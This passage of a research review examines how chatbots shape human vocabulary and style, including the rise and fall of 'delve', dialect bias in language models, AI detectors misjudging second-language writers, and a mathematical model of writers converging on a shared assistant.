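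In the same podcasts, "pandemic" and "vaccine" became less common as COVID-19 receded, while "gpu" and "python" rose with interest in machine learning. The words typical of ChatGPT share no subject that could explain their rise, and the timing also points to ChatGPT. When Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of 28 earlier dates in place of the launch date, the top 36 words showed almost no change in trend.

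The average effect was modest. Relative to their counterfactuals, use of the 36 words grew about 7% a year faster after the launch than before it, or about 11% over 18 months. The study also reports that the typical word peaked about 50% above its counterfactual, but a peak overstates the usual increase.

Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer. Speakers therefore seem to have added some of the model's vocabulary without giving up their own, which is a weaker effect than homogenization. The study covers only English-speaking podcast hosts and their guests, who may use AI more than most people.

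### The fall of "delve"

Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then declined. The table shows how far use was above or below its counterfactual, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after the launch | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
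| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |
| Mixed sample | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |

The drop from the peak in science and technology is clear, because the two intervals don't overlap. It is less certain that "delve" is now rarer than it would have been without ChatGPT. Only the mixed sample supports this on its own, and only barely (*p* = 0.05). But all five estimates are negative, which makes this more likely.

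Spoken use of "delve" may have declined because newer models use the word less. When GPT-3.5 edited abstracts, the odds that a text contained "delve" were about 380 times as high as in the originals. For GPT-4o they were 40 times as high, and for GPT-5 they were slightly lower than in the originals. But the spoken decline began around May 2024, when GPT-4o became free to use, and GPT-4o still heavily overused the word. The change of model therefore probably didn't start the decline, though it may have kept it going.

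The other likely cause is that people began to avoid a word they knew as a sign of AI. Some writers say they avoid such signs. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches about AI at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* that he now avoids em dashes and worries that readers will think AI wrote his work. Avoidance would also explain how "delve" could fall below its counterfactual in the mixed sample, where it had never clearly risen, because speakers who never picked up the word from AI can still learn to avoid it.

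Spoken use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high, even though GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that earlier models favoured. If speakers simply followed the latest model, these words should have declined along with "delve". A better explanation is that speakers avoid "delve" because it is more notorious as an AI word. Yakura and colleagues didn't test this directly. They didn't check, for example, whether the words that news articles mocked most often declined the most.

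### A game with a chatbot

Podcasts can't show how a word gets from a chatbot into someone's speech, because Yakura and colleagues don't know which speakers used ChatGPT. A host may have picked up "delve" from another host. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 496 people. They registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the results.

Each participant saw six pictures and chatted in writing with GPT-4o to work out which one was the target. The researchers had instructed the model to stick to one randomly assigned word from each of nine pairs of everyday synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug" or "fix" and "repair". After each of 12 rounds, the participant described the target picture aloud. The participant then did three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing three new pictures aloud for an imagined human player, with no chatbot present.

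| Stage | Used the chatbot's word | Used the other word |
|---|---|---|
| During the game | 61% | 17% |
| New pictures, after the puzzles | 58% | 23% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because people sometimes used both words or neither. When participants later had to choose between the two words for a picture, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. This may help to explain the podcast results, since people who have heard that "delve" is a sign of AI can avoid it, but not words they picked up without noticing.

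Participants were assigned at random, so the chatbot clearly caused the difference. The effect also outlasted the conversation and carried over to pictures they hadn't seen before. But they had only a few minutes to forget the words, and the new task was so similar to the game that it may have reminded them. They had also practised the words aloud during the game. The experiment doesn't show that someone who said "mug" that day would still prefer it a week later. Choosing between "cup" and "mug" is also easier than taking up "delve", which many people hardly ever say.

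The effect was about as large as in studies of two people talking to each other, so people may respond to AI much as they respond to each other. But millions of people chat with the same model and encounter the same habits, whereas a person's friends have different habits that influence them in different ways. A chatbot also replies to what people say, which a television programme can't do. This could give it more influence than broadcasting had, since teenagers' social lives in Glasgow predicted their pronunciation better than their television viewing did.

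### After people stop using AI

The longest test of whether convergence persists after people stop using AI concerns ideas more than words. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 61 university students did two creative tasks each day for a week, listing unusual uses for an everyday object in three minutes and proposing new features for a product. Of these students, 31 used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 and the other 30 worked alone. Everyone worked alone on days 1 and 7, and again 30 days after the experiment, when the only task was to list uses for a sponge.

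The ChatGPT group's advantage in creativity during the five days had largely gone by day 7. The similarity among their answers seemed to last longer. The table gives two measures of similarity for the lists of uses. The first compares meanings, with identical answers scoring 1. The second counts strings of characters that two answers share. The averages for days 2 to 6 come from the published daily figures.

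| Day | Meaning: worked alone | Meaning: ChatGPT group | Shared strings: worked alone | Shared strings: ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no ChatGPT) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 3.44 | 3.51 |
| 2 to 6 (average) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 3.15 | 7.59 |
| 7 (no ChatGPT) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 2.76 | 3.74 |
| 30 (no ChatGPT) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 1.45 | 2.34 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the convergence persisted for a month. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one three-minute task and two small groups. The gap in meaning was also twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, which is odd for an effect that should fade, although the object was different each time. Students may have kept using ChatGPT on their own during the month. List length could also matter, because the former ChatGPT users listed more kinds of use for the sponge (5.4 on average, compared with 4.3), and longer lists have more chances to overlap.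 De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis offers only tentative support for a lasting effect.

Even if the effect is real, the students may not have kept ChatGPT's style. Two people who both suggest scrubbing a pan with a sponge will share some strings of characters whatever their style, and a hurried list leaves little room for style. Wording can also become more varied while ideas become more alike. Johnson, Duckworth and Green found this pattern when they compared personal statements by 372,793 university applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release, and using AI had the same two effects in three controlled experiments. Someone who stops using a model might therefore keep its ideas and lose its phrasing, or the reverse. To test whether the phrasing lasts, researchers would need to compare the unaided writing of former users and non-users weeks after the users stopped, looking at features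 such as sentence length, punctuation and word choice.

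## Dialects, second-language writers and the standard that models favour

Most of the models that researchers have tested default to standard American English, so writers who already use it lose little by writing with a model. People who grew up with another variety of English, or with another language, have the most to lose. They may also have the most to gain, because readers have long penalized them for writing differently.

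### One autocomplete for Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The researchers didn't ask the model for American suggestions, but the first food it offered was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

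| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts on the same topic | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Texts that a program correctly identified as Indian or American | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Average time per text, Indian writers | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, American writers | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

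The email result is the most informative, because a request for leave contains few references to food or festivals. On emails written with suggestions, the program did barely better than the 55% it would have scored by calling every author Indian. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

A similarity score can't show which group moved towards the other, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared groups in which only one side had suggestions. With suggestions, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to that of unaided Americans, and Americans' writing moved 0.12 closer to that of unaided Indians. The Indian writers therefore appear to have moved further, but the researchers didn't test the difference between the two figures. Their significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent,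 although each comparison involves only 50 to 65 writers.

The content also changed. One participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned the lamps but added "joyous celebrations" and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", phrases that could describe almost any festival.

Indian writers in the study saved 35% of their time and Americans 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. The abstract's claim that Americans gained more efficiency is true only per suggestion. To save as much time as the Americans, the Indian writers accepted more suggestions and took 53% of their final text from the model, compared with 42% for the Americans.

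### How models judge people by their dialect

Models also read and assess what people write, for example when an employer uses one to screen applicants. Much of the research on this concerns African American English, which more than 30 million people speak. In its grammar, "he be walking to school" means that he regularly walks there.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method in which linguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and others in standard American English. Without mentioning race, they then measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with particular adjectives.

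The models linked African American English with words like "lazy" and "stupid" and with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. Yet when the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive statements. Training on human feedback seems to have improved those open answers without clearly changing the hidden associations.

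Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the hidden stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded among people since 1933. That comparison is uneven, because the older studies asked people openly about African Americans, and people may have held worse views than they admitted.

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found similar prejudice in German. They paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, with standard German versions, and presented each pair to ten models as the work of two writers. The models had to assign adjectives to the writers and make decisions about them, such as which writer should visit a job fair's stall for psychiatrists and which should visit the stall for farmworkers. On education, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for adjectives and 0.91 for decisions,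 where 1 means the model always followed the stereotype and 0 means no bias.

These scores measure how consistent a bias is more than how strong it is. The model had to pick one writer each time, so even a slight preference could produce the same choice every time. The models were reacting to more than errors, since the bias was weaker for every trait except friendliness when Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect with standard German full of random typos and swapped words. In decisions based on writing samples, the larger model in a family was more biased in all 22 comparisons that showed a significant difference.

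The models usually showed more bias when they were told outright that someone wrote in a dialect. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, by contrast, naming a race had produced favourable answers. The likely reason for the difference is that companies train models not to disparage racial groups but pay little attention to dialects.

Tests published in 2026 found the same prejudice in somewhat newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in dialect and the other in standard English. The gap in favour of standard English grew when the models saw both tweets together, as they would when ranking job applicants, though this was less consistent in other versions of Llama. Training a model to give both tweets the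 same score reduced the gap on some traits when it read them separately, but didn't reliably help when it compared them. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from several parts of the world. Nine had more negative associations with African American English in a scenario about neighbours, and all ten did in a scenario about roommates.

Dialect can also change how a model interprets a text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had six open models label tweets in African American English, and then their standard English translations, as positive, negative or neutral. To limit the effect of bad translations, the researchers looked at tweets that kept their label after translation into standard English and back. Gemma 3 gave the standard version a different label for 13% of these tweets, and Llama 3.1 did so for 48%. According to *Some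 Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), earlier research found that models also reason less well when a question is in African American English.

Kondapally and colleagues used models from 2024, and *LLMs Silently Correct* used models from 2024 and 2025. Today's best models may understand dialects better, but Bui and colleagues' results for larger models suggest that greater ability alone won't remove the prejudice.

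### What models write in return

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. They counted ten distinctive features of each variety in both the messages and the replies.

| Variety of the message | Features in the replies, as a share of those in the messages |
|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% |
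| Standard British | 72% |
| Indian | 16% |
| Nigerian | 13% |
| Kenyan | 10% |
| Irish | 4% |
| African American, Scottish, Singaporean | 3% each |
| Jamaican | 2% |

The model was replying to these messages, not editing them, so the low figures alone don't show that it did anything wrong. A Bostonian answering a letter from a friend in Kingston wouldn't write in Jamaican English either. The native speakers' ratings are better evidence of harm, because they rated replies to the eight non-standard varieties 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending than replies to the two standard ones. British writers were affected too. Distinctively British spelling appeared in 45% of their messages but only about 5% of the replies.

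*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested models on a task in which dialect would be appropriate. The researchers took 100 excerpts from interviews in which African Americans talked to an interviewer they knew well, and had models write what the next speaker would most naturally say. Gemini 2.5 Flash was very good at spotting five features of the dialect when it could reason first, with an F1 score of 0.91. But only 5.0% of the turns it wrote contained any of those features, compared with 7.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 14% for the real speakers.

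The gap may be smaller than it looks. With only 100 human turns, the true human rate could plausibly be as low as 9%. The program that counted the features was trained on the collection of interviews that the human turns came from, so it may have detected the features more easily in those turns. Still, Gemini's low rate can't be due to a failure to recognize the dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reward models give lower scores to answers in African American English, so training may make models less likely to use a dialect they can recognize.

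*LLMs Silently Correct* found that six models assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to a dialect one, even after a tweet had begun in African American English. This may partly reflect a preference for machine-written text, because Gemini wrote the standard versions while the dialect versions came from real tweets. The results were less stable when the models had to choose between the two continuations. Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63% of the time in one sample and 43% in another.

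### The case for standard English on demand

A free tool that produces standard English is a great help to many people. A biologist in Kathmandu has to write for journals that don't welcome Nepali turns of phrase. In 2023, Tatsuya Amano and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists in eight countries. Non-native speakers of English were about two and a half times as likely as native speakers to say that a journal had rejected their work because of the writing. Before chatbots, they could pay an editor, ask a colleague for help or accept the greater risk of rejection.

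In an experiment with nearly half a million people on an online job market, Emma Wiles and colleagues gave some of them automatic help with the spelling, grammar and style of their CVs. Employers hired the people who got help about 8% more often and showed no sign of being less satisfied with their work. The tool was simpler than today's chatbots, so at least some of the benefit of writing help comes from correcting a text without rewriting it in a new voice.

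In science, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in 2025 that researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers after they began writing with a model, depending on the archive. The increase was smaller for researchers likely to be native English speakers. This is weaker evidence than the hiring experiment, because people who take up AI may have been about to publish more anyway. But it fits with research cited by Utami and Sasano that found non-native speakers use models more in academic writing.

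Standard prose also protects people from prejudiced readers. Bui and colleagues cite research showing that German dialect speakers earn less and are at a disadvantage in hiring. An applicant who removes the dialect from a cover letter avoids that penalty, whether a person or a model reads it. The applicant can still use the dialect elsewhere, as many people already write differently to employers and family. Critics who object to this on behalf of linguistic diversity are asking the people with the least power to risk lower pay and fewer job offers to preserve it.

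That argument is strong when the writer has asked for standard English, but the advantage may shrink as more people write with models. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose had been linked to a higher chance of publication, but was linked to a lower chance in papers written with a model. If reviewers stop treating polished prose as a sign of quality, second-language writers will gain less from producing it. Using a model this way also leaves the prejudice against other kinds of English in place, and gives readers fewer chances to learn that good ideas can be expressed in Nigerian English.

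The standard that models favour is also tied to social class. Sourati and colleagues cite research which found that college application essays written by models most resembled those of affluent applicants. A poorer applicant who uses a model may welcome the resemblance, but it could hide the background that an admissions officer wants to learn about.

### Whether speakers want a model to use their dialect

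In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans how a model should write in seven situations. For each one, participants could choose mainstream English, African American English, a switch between the two, automatic adaptation to the user, or no preference. They mostly wanted mainstream English or the switch. They favoured mainstream English for emails, and were more open to automatic adaptation when a model completed their text messages.

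The same researchers had 228 Black Americans judge passages that GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral had written in African American English. The raters found the passages about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans speaking, and did not find them mocking. Fleisig and colleagues got a much worse result when they told models to match the style of a message. Ratings for stereotyping rose by 9% when GPT-3.5 did this, and were 18% higher for GPT-4's imitations than for GPT-3.5's, although GPT-4 understood the messages better. A Singaporean rater called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply "slightly cringeworthy".

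Two differences may explain the conflicting results. Sandoval and colleagues gave the models two to five genuine examples of the dialect and had them continue a speaker's own words, whereas Fleisig and colleagues' models were replying to someone else. Replying to people in their dialect may seem like doing an impression of them, rather than following their lead as a continuation does.

Imitation also becomes caricature when a model uses too many dialect features or puts them in the wrong places. Only 14 of the 100 human turns that De Timmerman and colleagues examined contained any of the five features they counted, so a chatbot that put one in every sentence would not sound like those speakers. They cite a finding that speakers of African American English liked chatbots less as the density of dialect features increased. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large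 Language Models* (2026) found that three models from 2024 didn't use the dialect's grammar the way native speakers do.

Models can be made to write dialect more accurately. *LLMs Silently Correct* steered models' activations towards African American English, and three native speakers compared the results with ordinary output without knowing which was which. They thought the steered text matched the dialect better in 73% of cases, and the ordinary text in 10%. They flagged the steered text as exaggerated in 5% of cases, and the ordinary text in 35%. All three were on the research team, so outside raters might be less enthusiastic.

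De Timmerman and colleagues argue that a model should adapt without being told to, because having to ask burdens people who are already at a disadvantage. Many of Sandoval and colleagues' participants wanted to decide for themselves. The two positions are easier to reconcile in editing than in conversation. A model editing a text can leave the writer's "ain't" alone without being asked, but in conversation it can wait for an invitation before using "ain't" itself.

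### Writers mistaken for machines

Some people write in a way that readers now associate with AI. In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham suggested that "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT, and many Nigerians replied that it was an ordinary word in their English. The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' argued in a 2025 essay that ChatGPT writes like him, because he learned formal, carefully balanced prose at school. Juzek and Ward did not find "delve" especially common in any national variety of English, but a reader who wrongly suspects AI can still harm the writer.

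Software can make the same mistake. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI, and all seven misjudged the same fifth or so. They made few such mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. Many early detectors looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the word choice of the TOEFL essays, the error rate fell to about 12%.

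Newer detectors appear to be far more accurate. GPTZero, one of the seven, later reported wrongly flagging one of the same 91 essays, or 1.1%, but the essays were public by then and its developers could have tuned the detector to them. In 2025, Pangram reported wrongly flagging about 0.03% of roughly 25,000 essays by English learners. If 10,000 such essays were written without AI, the average 2023 detector would wrongly flag about 6,100 of them, compared with 110 at GPTZero's reported rate and 3 at Pangram's. Both newer figures come from companies that sell detectors, and schools that use older or cheaper ones may still get many more errors.

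Research on academic writing suggests that second-language writers use AI more. If they do, even a perfect detector would flag them more often. Some of them will have asked a model only to correct their grammar, but models often change far more. A university that treats every flag as proof of cheating would punish these students for using a tool that lets them compete with native speakers.

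## A mathematical model of many writers sharing one assistant

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how a population of writers ends up writing after years with the same assistant, which experiments lasting an hour or a month can't show. It does this for three ways of running the assistant. The equations cover wording, syntax and other features of style, not ideas.

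### How writers and the assistant change

The equations represent a writer's style as a list of probabilities, one for each way of writing something. A tenant might open 80% of messages with a greeting and go straight to the point in the other 20%. Probabilities suit style better than a single fixed value because the same person writes differently for different readers. The assistant has its own list for the same kind of message.

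In each round, writers see the assistant's suggestions and adjust:

new style = (1 − *α*) × old style + *α* × [(1 − *λ*) × preferred style + *λ* × assistant's style]

The preferred style never changes. The conformity weight *λ* runs from 0 (ignore the assistant) to 1 (copy it completely), and *α* sets how quickly writers change their style. If the assistant stays the same, writers end up at the mixture in the square brackets however quickly they change. With *α* at 0.2, they cover about 89% of the distance to it in ten rounds.

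Thejaswi and colleagues measure diversity with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compare two writers, they average the writers' lists to get a midpoint, *x*. For each writer, they add up *p* × log(*p*/*x*) over all the features, where *p* is the writer's probability for that feature, and they take the mean of the two totals. With natural logarithms, identical styles score 0 and styles with nothing in common score 0.69. A population's diversity is the average score over all pairs of writers.

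### Two writers under three arrangements

Suppose Priya prefers to open with a greeting 80% of the time and Tom 20%. Their assistant does so 60% of the time, and both writers have a *λ* of 0.5.

If the company never changes the assistant, Priya ends up at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and Tom at 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

The company might instead keep retraining the assistant on what its users write. The assistant then settles at a weighted average of the writers' preferred styles, where each writer's weight is their share of the training text multiplied by (1 − *λ*). With equal shares, that average is 0.5, so Priya ends up at 0.65 and Tom at 0.35. The gap between them is still 0.3, although the norm has moved.

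With personalised assistants, each writer has a separate copy. A fraction *ρ* of the feedback to each copy comes from its own user and the rest from everyone. Writers with the same *λ* then keep this share of their distance from the population's average:

share kept = (1 − *λ*) / (1 − *ρλ*)

If *ρ* is 0.5, the share is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. Priya's preference is 0.3 above the average, so she ends up 0.2 above it, at 0.7, and Tom ends up at 0.3. Their copies settle at 0.6 and 0.4. If *ρ* is 1, both writers return to their preferred styles.

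| Arrangement | Priya | Tom | Gap | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred styles | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.193 |
| Fixed shared assistant | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.046 |
| Shared assistant retrained on both writers | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.046 |
| Half-personalised feedback | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.082 |
| Fully personalised feedback | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.193 |

Halving the gap removes about three quarters of the measured diversity, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap. The divergence also depends on the writers' values, not only the gap between them, so a gap of 0.3 between 0.95 and 0.65 would score 0.077 instead of 0.046.

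Retraining leaves the gap unchanged only if both writers conform equally. If Priya's *λ* were 0.2 and Tom's 0.8, a fixed assistant would leave them at 0.76 and 0.52. Retraining would bring them to about 0.78 and 0.58, because Priya puts more of her own style into the training text and Tom follows the retrained assistant more closely. Writers who conform least therefore have the most influence on the retrained assistant.

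In the model, the company's original choice of 0.6 has no effect on where the retrained assistant settles. This seems unrealistic, because a real company would probably repeat its preference training with every release and pull the assistant back towards the style it wants. Real assistants are more likely to fall between the fixed and retrained cases.

### Why writers may conform too much

Thejaswi and colleagues also ask what happens when writers choose *λ* themselves, an idea they borrow from research on hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that both can use. The firms pick in random order. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second has to take the algorithm's second choice,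 whereas its own evaluator might have ranked someone better first.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm that each of two firms benefits from using, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. This loss occurs when everything is working normally, whereas earlier warnings about monoculture concerned unexpected shocks, such as a disease that wipes out a field of identical crops.

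In the version for writing, three things determine a writer's payoff: a reward *b* for being close to the assistant's clear, familiar style, a cost *c* for departing from their own preferred style, and a value *θ* for differing from other writers. Each is multiplied by a squared distance. If everyone has the same values, writers choose:

*λ* = (*b* − *θ*) / (*b* − *θ* + *c*)

or zero if *b* is no greater than *θ*. The best *λ* for the group has the same formula with 2*θ* in place of *θ*, because a difference between two writers benefits both of them. When Tom starts greeting people more often, Priya stands out less, and Tom has no reason to count that loss. It affects her even if she never conforms at all.

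The "price of monoculture" is the diversity at the group's best *λ* divided by the diversity at the *λ* that writers choose. These examples come from putting numbers into the published formulas.

| *b* | *c* | *θ* | *λ* writers choose | Best *λ* for the group | Price of monoculture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
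| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0 | 121 |

In the row where *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, everyone gives up half of what distinguishes them from the assistant, although the group would do best if nobody gave up anything. When *b* is 10, clarity is worth so much that near-uniformity is also best for the group, and the price of anarchy falls almost to 1. If *θ* is zero, it is exactly 1, and conformity is just useful standardization, like an agreed spelling.

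The price can never exceed (1 + *θ*/*c*)², but this limit grows without bound as *c* shrinks relative to *θ*. When *c* is small relative to *θ*, writers want to stand out from one another but have little attachment to their own way of writing, so little keeps them from conforming once the reward for it exceeds *θ*.

The price is a ratio of diversities, so a huge price doesn't necessarily mean a huge harm. Between the two rows where *b* is 2, the price rises from 4 to 121, but the loss in the writers' total payoff falls by two thirds. In both rows, the gain in clarity from conforming exactly cancels the group's loss of contrast. The remaining loss comes from writers moving away from their own styles, which they are less attached to in the last row.

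For the hiring problem, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best arrangement is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by acting in their own interest, provided that rankings are more often right than wrong about any two candidates. This limit applies to the total quality of the people hired, so comparing it with the price of monoculture, which has no limit, would be misleading. The two results don't show that sharing an assistant does more harm in writing than in hiring.

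The formulas for *λ* also assume that writers differ from the assistant in unrelated ways, which requires more features than writers. Priya and Tom don't meet this condition, because they are two writers compared on one habit. In an appendix, Thejaswi and colleagues extend the result, under extra conditions, to writers on opposite sides of the assistant, like Priya and Tom. For writers on the same side, the result can reverse. If two people use a greeting 70% and 90% of the time and the assistant uses one 60% of the time, the first person makes the second more distinctive by moving towards the assistant. Being on the same side may be common, since nearly everyone used "delve" less than GPT-3.5 did.

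The payoffs leave out readers too. Thejaswi and colleagues note that readers may value variety, and conclude that the true loss is larger than their formulas give. But readers also save time when a text is clear, and *b* includes only the writer's gain from clarity.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The assumption that preferences stay fixed is doubtful, because people in the picture game by Yakura and colleagues often preferred the chatbot's words afterwards. If Priya's and Tom's preferences drifted even slowly towards a fixed assistant, both would eventually greet people 60% of the time.

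Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study what happens when users' preferences drift while a company retrains its model on the answers they pick. This retraining amplifies small advantages. Suppose a model uses a phrase 60% of the time, and users who see one draft with it and one without pick the draft with the phrase 55% of the time. Retraining on their picks raises the phrase's share to 62.4%, and about 25 rounds raise it above 95%. If users also come to prefer what they see most, an option with a large enough lead at the start can displace all the others. They show that adding enough outside data to each round of retraining prevents this and leads to the same stable mix from any starting point. They assume that all users share the same preferences, so their result concerns variety in a model's output more than differences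 between writers.

Conformity may not stay constant either. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models people who choose how much effort to spend telling an assistant what they want. People with common tastes accept the default, those with less common tastes explain themselves, and the most unusual write alone. People whose tastes are just common enough for them to accept the default end up with text furthest from what they wanted.

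Retraining on the results makes the assistant's output narrower and the assistant harder to steer, so more people accept the default. If everyone uses the assistant and tastes have some outer limit, all texts eventually become identical in that feature. This is much worse than Priya and Tom's stable gap of 0.3 because *λ* in effect rises over time. Castro and colleagues also find that diversity never falls below a certain level if people can write without the assistant. In their simulations, diversity falls and recovers in cycles, as the most unusual writers stop using the assistant and put variety back into the training text. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) also models people's use of AI as depending on how well it performs.

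Thejaswi and colleagues don't allow for people who deliberately avoid an AI style, whose *λ* would be below zero. With a *λ* of −0.25, Tom would greet people only 10% of the time, half as often as without the assistant. Writers may have avoided "delve" in a similar way. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in research abstracts after March and April 2024, about when researchers identified them as AI words. Avoidance adds diversity if only some people do it, but if everyone drops the same words, their writing becomes more alike in another way.

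The writers in these equations never influence each other directly. The equations adapt an older theory of how opinions spread. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) sets out one version, in which people combine their original opinion with the current opinions of those around them. Thejaswi and colleagues replace those other people with the assistant. If Priya and Tom each give their own preferences a weight of 0.5, a fixed assistant 0.3 and each other 0.2, they end up at about 0.66 and 0.41, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.3 to 0.25. Contact could also preserve differences if most of Tom's friends write as bluntly as he does.

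An assistant's word choices can also spread to people who never use it. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which one source never changes its preferred word. The word spread much further when that source had many connections than when it was an ordinary speaker, and it reached people with no direct link to the source.

The simulations by Thejaswi and colleagues use invented writers, so they can't test any of these assumptions. Each run had 100 writers, ten abstract features and 200 rounds, with styles, preferences and conformity drawn at random. Diversity started at about 0.175. It ended at 0.057 with a shared, retrained assistant, 0.095 when two thirds of the feedback was personal, and 0.171 with full personalisation. In every arrangement, diversity fell below its final level around the fifth round and then partly recovered. The researchers attribute this dip to the personalised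 copies all starting out the same, but it also occurs with a fixed assistant. A likelier reason is that they drew each writer's starting style independently of the preferred one, and a mixture of two random styles tends to be closer to the average. Real writers who start from their preferred style may not show this dip.

### What researchers would have to measure

The assistant's style is the easiest quantity to measure, since anyone can send the assistant the same prompts after each release and count features of its replies. Measuring people's preferred styles is harder because it requires unaided writing from before they started using AI, and more unaided writing from later to check whether those preferences have changed.

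An experiment could estimate *λ*. Researchers would randomly assign people an assistant that greets either 40% or 80% of the time, and wait for their habits to settle. If the two groups ended up 20 percentage points apart, *λ* would be 20/40, or 0.5. The picture game was close to this test, because the chatbot used a word either always or never. Participants' use of the word afterwards differed by 36 points, which would put *λ* at about 0.36. But the game was short, and few people care whether they say "cup" or "mug". Researchers would also need separate estimates for assisted and unaided writing, because someone who sends the assistant's email drafts unchanged has a *λ* near 1 in their emails and perhaps near 0 in their diary.

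Only the companies know whose text they use for retraining and how much of the feedback is specific to one user. Whether existing personalisation products come anywhere near a *ρ* of 1 is a separate question.

The payoffs are the least known part of the model. The hiring experiment with CVs measured something like *b*, but only for one kind of document. Bonuses for originality made people keep less of a model's text, so researchers can change how much writers gain from standing out. But nobody has measured how much writers value standing out in ordinary emails and essays. Without estimates of *θ* and *c*, we can't use these equations to tell whether the convergence that researchers have found in published writing is wasteful or a reasonable exchange for clearer prose.

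## User settings against shared defaults

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can change how the assistant writes to them. How much variety these settings preserve depends on how many people use them and on whether a model can produce a different voice on request.

### What people can change

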